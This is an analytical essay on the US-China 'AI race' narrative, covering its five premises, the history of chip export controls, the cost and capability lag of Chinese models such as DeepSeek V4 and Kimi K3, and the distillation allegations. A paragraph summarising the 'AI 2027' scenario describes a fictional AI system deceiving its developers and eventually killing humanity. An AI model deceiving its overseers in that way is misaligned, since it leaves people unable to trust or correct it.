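# Why the AI race narrative survives surprising evidence, and how forecasters should update

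## What does the AI race narrative claim, and where did it come from?

In the AI race narrative, the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI capability first, and the winner will gain lasting dominance. This capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, or the superintelligence that some writers expect soon after it. American officials, company heads and essayists gradually developed the narrative between 2017 and 2025. US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China rest partly on it. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive also rest partly on it, because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to spend more on AI and put fewer obstacles in its way.

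### How developers build a large model

Mechanically, a large language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Developers feed the formula a stretch of text, have it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later, people or programs score the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model gains the ability to translate or program through this repeated training, without developers writing it in.

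Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the first phase of training is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. One high-end AI chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 475 years to do this, while ten thousand chips running at that rate would need about 17 days.

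*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that deep learning has improved steadily for at least a decade through the use of more data and computing power, a pattern called the scaling trend. Better algorithms also contribute. Forecasters measure their contribution as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If the factor is three, the model above needs 2 × 10^24 operations a year later, and less than 10^24 the year after that. A given capability can quickly become cheaper while frontier models, those at or near the best available, keep getting more expensive.

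Capability also passes from one developer to another. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the release can't be reversed. Others keep the weights private and sell only the model's outputs, but another developer can train a weaker model on those outputs. Through this process, called distillation, the developer gains part of the stronger model's ability without repeating the original research. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They reduce the compute available to Chinese developers but don't directly affect what those developers can download or read.

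### Five claims in one

Mateusz, who analysed the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people usually debate the narrative's conclusion, that America should race, and leave its premises unstated. His breakdown of the argument focuses on what a state could do with very powerful AI. A forecaster deciding how to update on a new model or chip needs a slightly different breakdown, into five claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

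(a) More training compute, with data and algorithms to match, reliably produces more capable models. This claim would be false if larger training runs stopped improving models, or if progress came to depend mostly on ideas that a lab with little compute could have as easily as a lab with a lot.

(b) AGI is near. Two people who agree on every fact about today's models can still differ by years on when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the narrative, expected AGI as soon as 2027. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he meant AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Others set the bar higher. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people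 on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved a good deal earlier.

(c) China is trying to reach AGI first. This is a claim about intention. Chinese companies could build even the world's best models without the Chinese state aiming for AGI, and a state could aim for AGI but pursue it badly.

(d) The first to arrive gains a decisive and lasting advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how proponents expect this to happen. AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research, which speeds up the leader's progress and widens its lead. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as human ones, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.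 The leader then applies the same systems to weapons, until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Claim (d) requires both a widening lead and the ability to turn it into military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the second, arguing that rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts doubt that any lead would last, because spies could steal the technology behind it.

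(e) Chip controls can preserve a lead. For this to be true, a shortage of compute has to be what limits China, the controls have to maintain that shortage, and Chinese substitutes have to arrive too slowly to matter.

### What the argument needs

The conclusion that the United States must race to AGI and keep chips from China depends on all five claims. Without (a), chips are the wrong thing to restrict. If AGI is forty years away, there is time to try diplomacy first. If China is not racing, the United States has no one to race, and its own efforts might provoke China to start. Without (d), a country that comes second loses money and prestige but keeps its independence. Without (e), export controls bring no lasting benefit.

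If a reader gives each of the five claims a probability of 80%, and the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So a reader who is confident in each claim should still think the whole narrative is more likely wrong than right. Even at 90% each, the probability that all five are true is only 59%.

The 33% figure is only a reference point, because the claims are not independent. Some support each other. If capability follows compute, AGI is more likely to be near, given how much compute companies are buying, and if AGI is visibly near, the Chinese leadership is more likely to notice and want it. A reader who gives (a) 80%, and gives each later claim 90% if the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 52%. Other claims weaken each other. Reasons to think China can catch up soon make the race feel urgent, but they also make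 it less likely that chip controls will hold China back. Five claims at 80% each can have a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the claims are always all true or all false together, and 0% if exactly one is false in every possible case, with each claim false in a different fifth of the cases.

One fair objection to this kind of calculation is that anyone can make an argument look weak by splitting it into enough steps. Another is that a policy can be justified even if the argument for it has less than an even chance of being right. A one-in-three chance of permanent subjection would justify a good deal of expense. Aschenbrenner reasons in roughly this way when he writes that the United States should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. But caution applies to the risks of racing as well. Claim (c) is unusual because the United States can make it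 true. Mateusz thinks an American crash programme might well set off the Chinese one it was meant to answer.

Two further premises often go unstated. One is that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to keep it under control, which Amadori and colleagues identify as central to the doctrine. If the builders can't control it, they gain nothing by being first. The other is that American dominance would be good. Adding a sixth claim at 80%, again treated as independent, lowers the 33% to 26%.

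### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's goals were for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. An American reader could see the plan as part of a race or as industrial policy. The State Council wrote of building China's "first-mover advantage" and called AI "a new focus of international competition", but it also conceded that China lacked high-end chips and major original results, and it gave a lot of space to industrial upgrading, an ageing population and public services.

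*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication *Transformer*, traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the new rhetoric almost immediately, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They accepted that it reflected real changes, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing ambitions for global leadership. But they worried that talk of a race carried its own dangers, in addition to those of an actual race. They thought the risks included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their distinction between the story and the race is still useful, because people can act on the story even when claim (c) is false.

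In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published *The Final Report*, which offered a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The report's sixteen chapters cover the military, intelligence work, talent, intellectual property and alliances, so "winning" meant something closer to staying ahead in general than to reaching a particular goal first. But the chapter on microelectronics contains an early form of claim (e), that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips.

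The Biden administration acted on that idea in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, worry about AGI was part of the motive from the start and grew after ChatGPT's release. Three ideas then became popular in Washington policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Restricting chips was a way to hold China back. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that every conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

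Mateusz dates the rise of the race argument later, to 2024. Both dates can be right, because people had spoken of an AI race for years without saying whether they meant a contest for markets and military strength or one for control of the world's future. In 2024 several prominent writers said plainly that they meant control of the world's future.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is the fullest version of the race narrative, and its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* covers the geopolitics. The argument starts with AGI arriving around 2027. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, he expects superintelligence to follow quickly, and with it billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. They would make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade.

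He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and about as large as the coalition's force. But the coalition had technology that he puts at 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is fast. He thinks the advantage would extend to nuclear deterrents, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers.

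His view of China in 2024 was less alarmed than his conclusion suggests. He rated Chinese models as comparable at best with those of second-tier American laboratories. He feared the moment when the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and described how China could then compete. It could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's version delivered two to three times less performance per dollar than an Nvidia equivalent, but a determined state could make up the difference by spending more. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories were ahead in algorithms, by a margin that might soon equal a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he judged their security so poor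 that China could steal the methods or the finished weights.

His version of claim (c) is therefore a prediction about how China will behave once (b) becomes obvious, and he holds (e) only in part. He called the chip controls "incredibly prescient" but expected them to fail unless the laboratories also locked down their secrets. He wants the lead partly for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States and its allies stop for six months at a dangerous point to check that their systems were under control, while a two-month lead would be too short for this. Once the outcome was clear, they would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted limits on the technology.

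The weakest step is from winning a war to lasting dominance. Mateusz also cites Iraq, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, as a place where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political order it wanted. Both men can be right about Iraq, because the goals changed. In 1991 the coalition wanted to drive an army out of Kuwait, while in later years Washington wanted to settle who governed in Baghdad. Deciding the future of a nuclear-armed country of 1.4 billion people looks more like the later goal. Aschenbrenner would reply that no historical gap in technology comes close to the one he has in mind. That may be so, but then the Gulf War is not much evidence either. He also worries about theft, and if rivals can copy the leader's weights, being first does not by itself keep anyone ahead.

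### What "winning" came to mean

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a milder version of the argument later in 2024. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny key chips to its rivals, and then offer them a share of the economic benefits if they joined its side. The bluntest version came that November from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for, made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a defence rating to give the project national priority. The report's definition of AGI begins with systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and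 ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence. Mateusz repeats the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the commissioners cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The most vivid version of the story is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It describes the near future in short, dated episodes. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China's government realises in 2026 what is happening, gathers much of the country's scarce AI computing power into one national project, and early in 2027 has spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. By the autumn the American lead is a matter of months, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system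 is deceiving them. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on for fear of China, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down, rebuilds its systems in a form that people can check, and keeps control. All five claims appear as events in the plot, including (e), since a shortage of chips keeps China behind. Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the premise that the winner can control what it has built, which "AI 2027" leaves open.

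By then, official policy was moving toward a different definition of winning. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the same week that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and several of his advisers did not believe AGI was imminent. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, defined winning as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it seeks through wide adoption of American products, faster construction of data centres and lighter regulation.

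People still called the contest a "race" after this change, but not all of the earlier claims still applied. A contest over whose chips and software the world uses needs neither (b) nor (d), because it makes sense even if AGI is decades away, and coming second means a smaller market share. Claim (e) is nearly reversed. Selling a chip to China gives away part of the lead if the aim is to reach AGI first, but the same sale can count as a small victory if the aim is to have the world build on American hardware. Nvidia, which makes the chips, made this second argument when it called the controls misguided. The aim also changes how to interpret evidence. A capable Chinese model that anyone can download is weak evidence about who will reach AGI first if its makers are still well behind the frontier, but it directly threatens a strategy of getting the world to run on American technology.

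## What did the cheaper Chinese models show?

Someone weighing the race narrative needs to know what a new Chinese model cost and how far it trailed the best American models when it came out. Both depend a good deal on definitions. "Cost" can mean the expense of training the model, the price its owner charges, or what a user spends to complete a task. Estimates of the lag in the first half of 2026 range from two to eight months.

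### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The first phase of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model could process at once took 119,000, and the last phase took 5,000.

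The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 American export rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and finished the first phase in under two months. Several design choices reduced the computing hours needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small routing component passes each token to a few specialised blocks. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. The engineers also had the chips exchange data while they were still calculating, so the links delayed the work less.

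An outsider can check part of this. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models, lists the same figure. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, a believable speed for that type of chip. The reported hours are therefore consistent with the size of the model and the amount of text. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but the only source for the amount of text is DeepSeek itself. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as many operations.

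The $5.6 million figure omits many costs. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", trial runs in which one component is changed to see what it contributed. Any failed runs on the way to the final design would be excluded too. Because the figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also omits salaries and doesn't show how much money a company needs before it can start. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another in-house model, one of the R1 series, and the cost table doesn't separately list the cost of making that model. A rival that already had DeepSeek's method could perhaps repeat the final run for $5.6 million, but developing the method cost more, by an amount the report doesn't give.

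R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 further by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out long chains of reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Many newspapers wrongly gave V3's $5.6 million as the figure for R1. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's own stage until September 2025, when a paper in *Nature* put it at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on H800 chips, again at $2 an hour. The two final runs therefore come to about $5.9 million, with the same costs left out. A January 2025 newsletter by Ege Erdil, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at 30 times lower cost. That figure compares the prices users paid, since OpenAI had not published what o1 cost to train.

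On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Sellers feared that if a good model needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. The $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month, but many more people now knew about it, and that was the main change. By the summer the shares had passed their earlier price, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Share prices move for many reasons, including tariffs and export rules that year, so the recovery is only weak evidence that the sellers had been wrong about chips, though it does show that investors soon stopped worrying about this.

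### The releases of 2026

For most of 2025, DeepSeek could still be seen as an exception among Chinese developers. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that year that DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best American ones and cost more to use than comparable ones. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, ran the tests. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model to date. It still trailed the leading American models, but CAISI took it as a sign that more Chinese developers were approaching the frontier.

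DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the larger version, V4 Pro, was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two estimates differed because they came from different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, a largely hidden set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 63%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also released in April, scored 78% on PortBench and 79% on ARC-AGI-2.

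Developers can tune a model to public tests, or the questions can leak into its training data, so the hidden tests deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the supposed race, but it limited the room for bias by fixing its list of tests before it saw any results. It also ran V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

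Z.ai, also in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Again the developer had claimed more, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. In mathematics, the leading models all scored above 94%, too high to tell them apart. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so a detail of the set-up can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

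Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the end of the month. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the model briefly ranked third in the world on an index in which the company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. By mid-September it was ninth, because American companies had released newer models.

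The government tests of K3 covered only hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks built around flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, but no open-weight model could have done this in these tests a few months earlier.

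Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max two weeks after K3. The Los Angeles Times, in *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, reported that the model appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's Fable 5 on leading benchmarks. After V4 and GLM-5.2, a reader has reason to discount such a claim until someone runs private tests. The newspaper counted five Chinese launches in eight weeks, including DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a smaller model notable for its price. Poe Zhao, an analyst in Beijing, told the newspaper that China now seemed to have a repeatable way of producing models near the frontier. That is the strongest conclusion from the summer, and it doesn't depend on whether any single model matched Fable 5.

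Z.ai and DeepSeek released improved versions of their models, GLM-5.3 in August and V4.1 Flash in September. Tencent and Alibaba followed in November with Hy4 and Qwen4-Max. According to the Korean OhmyNews report *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, Alibaba launched the preview of Qwen4-Max without benchmark scores, a parameter count or any plan to release the weights. Alibaba had promised in August to open the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, so openness is a commercial choice that Chinese companies can reverse.

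### How far behind were they?

Analysts measure a model's lag by counting the months between the date when the leaders first reached the same level and the model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this gap as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

"The same level" is hard to define because a model can be ahead on one test and behind on another. CAISI addresses this by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the results. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On its scale, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or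 about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To convert points into months, CAISI compares V4 Pro's score with the trend in earlier American models' scores.

Epoch AI does something similar with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking alone. Graylin gives the shortest estimate in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis that argues against the race narrative.

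| Source | Date | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open with closed models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch's combined index | 3 months |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Chinese with American models | No method given | 2 to 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open with closed models, 2026 | Epoch's combined index | 4 months |
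| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Several fields; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The rule for what counts as a match accounts for a surprising part of the spread in lag estimates. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Among these models, an analyst who looks for the closest score picks GPT-5 and gets a lag of eight months. An analyst who looks for the first closed model to score at least as high picks Gemini 3 Pro and gets five months. Epoch AI used a more generous rule. It recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results, and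 counted an open model as level with a leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Private tests give longer lags than public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, which is CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, though the agreement may be partly luck. The post adds that private tests can also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself.

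The estimates also compare different groups. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country, and some American models are open while some of Alibaba's best are closed. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Epoch notes that leading closed labs do not always release their strongest models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger than any of these estimates.

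Even a correctly measured lag covers only models that open ones have already matched. By yaroslavvb's count, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with an index score of 51. But Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would need to reach that score. AISI makes the same point about its own result. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. It was unknown whether open models could repeat those jumps as quickly. K3's results that July suggest they had not repeated them in three months.

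Reports often treat a difference in scores as a time lag. In October 2026, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, The Business Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He was comparing scores on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model got 83.4. If the score is roughly the share of questions a model gets right, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes. The two scores don't show how long the difference would take to close, and only three of the top 15 models on the list were Chinese. The difference also depends on the test conditions. OhmyNews reports that on a very hard set of academic questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 and Opus 5 scored 56.3 when neither could use tools. When both could search and run code, they scored 63.9 and 63.6.

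Based on the independent tests, a reasonable estimate of the Chinese models' lag in mid-2026 is four to eight months, and closer to eight on tasks the developers could not have prepared for. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is hard to weigh because he gives neither a source nor a method. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a survey of American perceptions of Chinese AI, Qian finds that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year.

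The size of the gap is more certain than whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking shrank. Epoch's general estimate grew slightly over a similar period, from three months to four. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It suggested the lag might reach nine months. Some of the apparent decline since July comes from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. The nine-month figure is also a forecast that assumes Chinese developers will find it harder to get chips and help from American models.

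### Cheap to train, cheap to buy, cheap to use

Most claims about low cost in 2026 concern prices, which can mislead in several ways. Model companies charge by the token, with separate rates for new input, input cached from earlier use, and output. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million new input tokens, $0.0145 per million cached input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. V4 Pro therefore cost more than twice as much for new input but about a fifth as much for cached input.

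Suppose a user has a model fix a fault in a program. The model works in many small steps and rereads its notes at each one, so an attempt uses 50,000 fresh input tokens, 2 million cached input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. At the prices above, an attempt costs $0.22 with V4 Pro and $0.32 with GPT-5.4 mini. If V4 Pro succeeds 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 90%, and the user keeps trying until the program works, the average cost of a working program is $0.22/0.6, or $0.37, with V4 Pro and $0.32/0.9, or $0.36, with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro is then slightly more expensive per working program, even though each attempt is cheaper. These figures don't include the cost of training. If a model cost $5.6 million to train and did 100 million such jobs, each job would have to bring in 5.6 cents above its running cost to pay back the training.

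The success rates in that example are invented. On real tasks that both models solved, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. AISI found larger gaps. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, a factor of 45. For Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the figures were $15.17 and $6.12, a factor of 2.5. The Los Angeles Times reported an even larger ratio from Artificial Analysis, $3.15 for Fable 5 and $0.03 for V4 Flash.

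Most of this disagreement arises because CAISI and AISI chose different American models for comparison. CAISI looked for the cheapest one of similar ability, while AISI used Anthropic's largest models from some months earlier, which were never meant to be cheap. Fable 5 was much stronger than V4 Flash, so the factor of about 100 compares a top model with a budget one. Comparisons like CAISI's are more useful to a company that wants the cheapest model able to do a given job, and they showed a real but modest Chinese advantage in spring 2026.

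The price gap probably grew afterwards. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on V4 Pro cost $1.19 at July prices. At the prices in CAISI's May comparison, the same tokens would have cost $1.45 even if all of them had come from the cache, so DeepSeek must have cut its prices in between. In November, OhmyNews put the price of a million output tokens at about $0.60 for DeepSeek, $2.50 for Tencent and $14 for GPT-5.2.

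A low price doesn't necessarily mean that a model is cheap to run. Lea told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese providers were caught in "a brutal price war" and were putting market share ahead of profit, and he thought the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. DeepSeek also ran short of computing power. OhmyNews, in *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, reports that use of V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, quadrupled in two months to 59 trillion tokens a week. On 16 November DeepSeek limited free users' daily usage and reserved the capacity for paying customers. Even if each answer needs little computing power, enough of them will use up a data centre's capacity. Alibaba took a different approach to saving with Qwen4-Max, which reportedly uses about half as many tokens per attempt and cuts the cost per task by 58%.

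### The distillation allegations

If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, the training was cheap partly because American developers had already paid for some of the work. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers in general. According to the Korea Times, they spoke of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities". Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

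Distillation is a well-established technique. DeepSeek openly used it on its own models, training V3 on the reasoning of an R1 model. Claims that the Chinese models of 2026 owe much to the outputs of American models remain allegations. Graylin doubts them because more than 40% of the world's AI papers come from China and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Chinese labs could therefore have made the advances themselves, but even a lab with excellent researchers may copy when copying is cheaper. Graylin also thinks that nearly all labs distil from one another. If so, the accusation is more plausible, though less scandalous. Technology also flows from Chinese labs to American companies. Cursor, for example, built a coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

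The test results offer only weak clues. The Decoder, in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results. If American models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their answers can't learn the skill from them. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, and heavy reliance on cautious American models should have put it further behind in hacking than overall.

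Better evidence may come as copying gets harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and that American companies increasingly hide their models' chains of reasoning, which are the most useful part to copy. If Chinese labs had relied heavily on American outputs, their lag should grow over the following months. But the US Commerce Department also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore come from either the barriers to copying or the tighter chip rules.

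## Is China in fact racing to build AGI first?

Claim (c) in the race narrative, that China is trying to reach AGI first, is about intention, so a capable Chinese model isn't enough to settle it. The answer also depends on what "race" means. It could mean that Chinese and American companies are competing for customers, that the Chinese state is directing a sprint to AGI, or that the two countries' armed forces are competing to use AI in weapons and command. Each would produce different evidence, and people often treat signs of commercial competition as proof of a state sprint.

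### What each kind of race would look like

In a commercial race, companies raise their own money, advertise their results and undercut each other's prices. The state may help with cheap land or electricity, but it doesn't need to merge the companies. A state sprint would look more like the Manhattan Project. The government would make AGI an explicit goal, probably with a deadline, pay for one or two enormous training runs, move the best chips and researchers into the project, and stop those researchers from publishing. A military race would appear in defence budgets and in the equipment of the armed forces. Countries could pursue one without any interest in AGI, since a drone that recognises tanks doesn't need general intelligence.

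| Sign | Commercial competition | State sprint for AGI | Military competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors and customers | The state, for a few huge training runs | Defence budgets |
| Computing power | Spread among rival companies | The best chips gathered in one project | Separate, secured military systems |
| Openness | Papers, product launches, some open weights | Researchers stop publishing | Secret from the start |
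| Stated goal | Sales and market share | AGI, often by a date | Better weapons and faster decisions |

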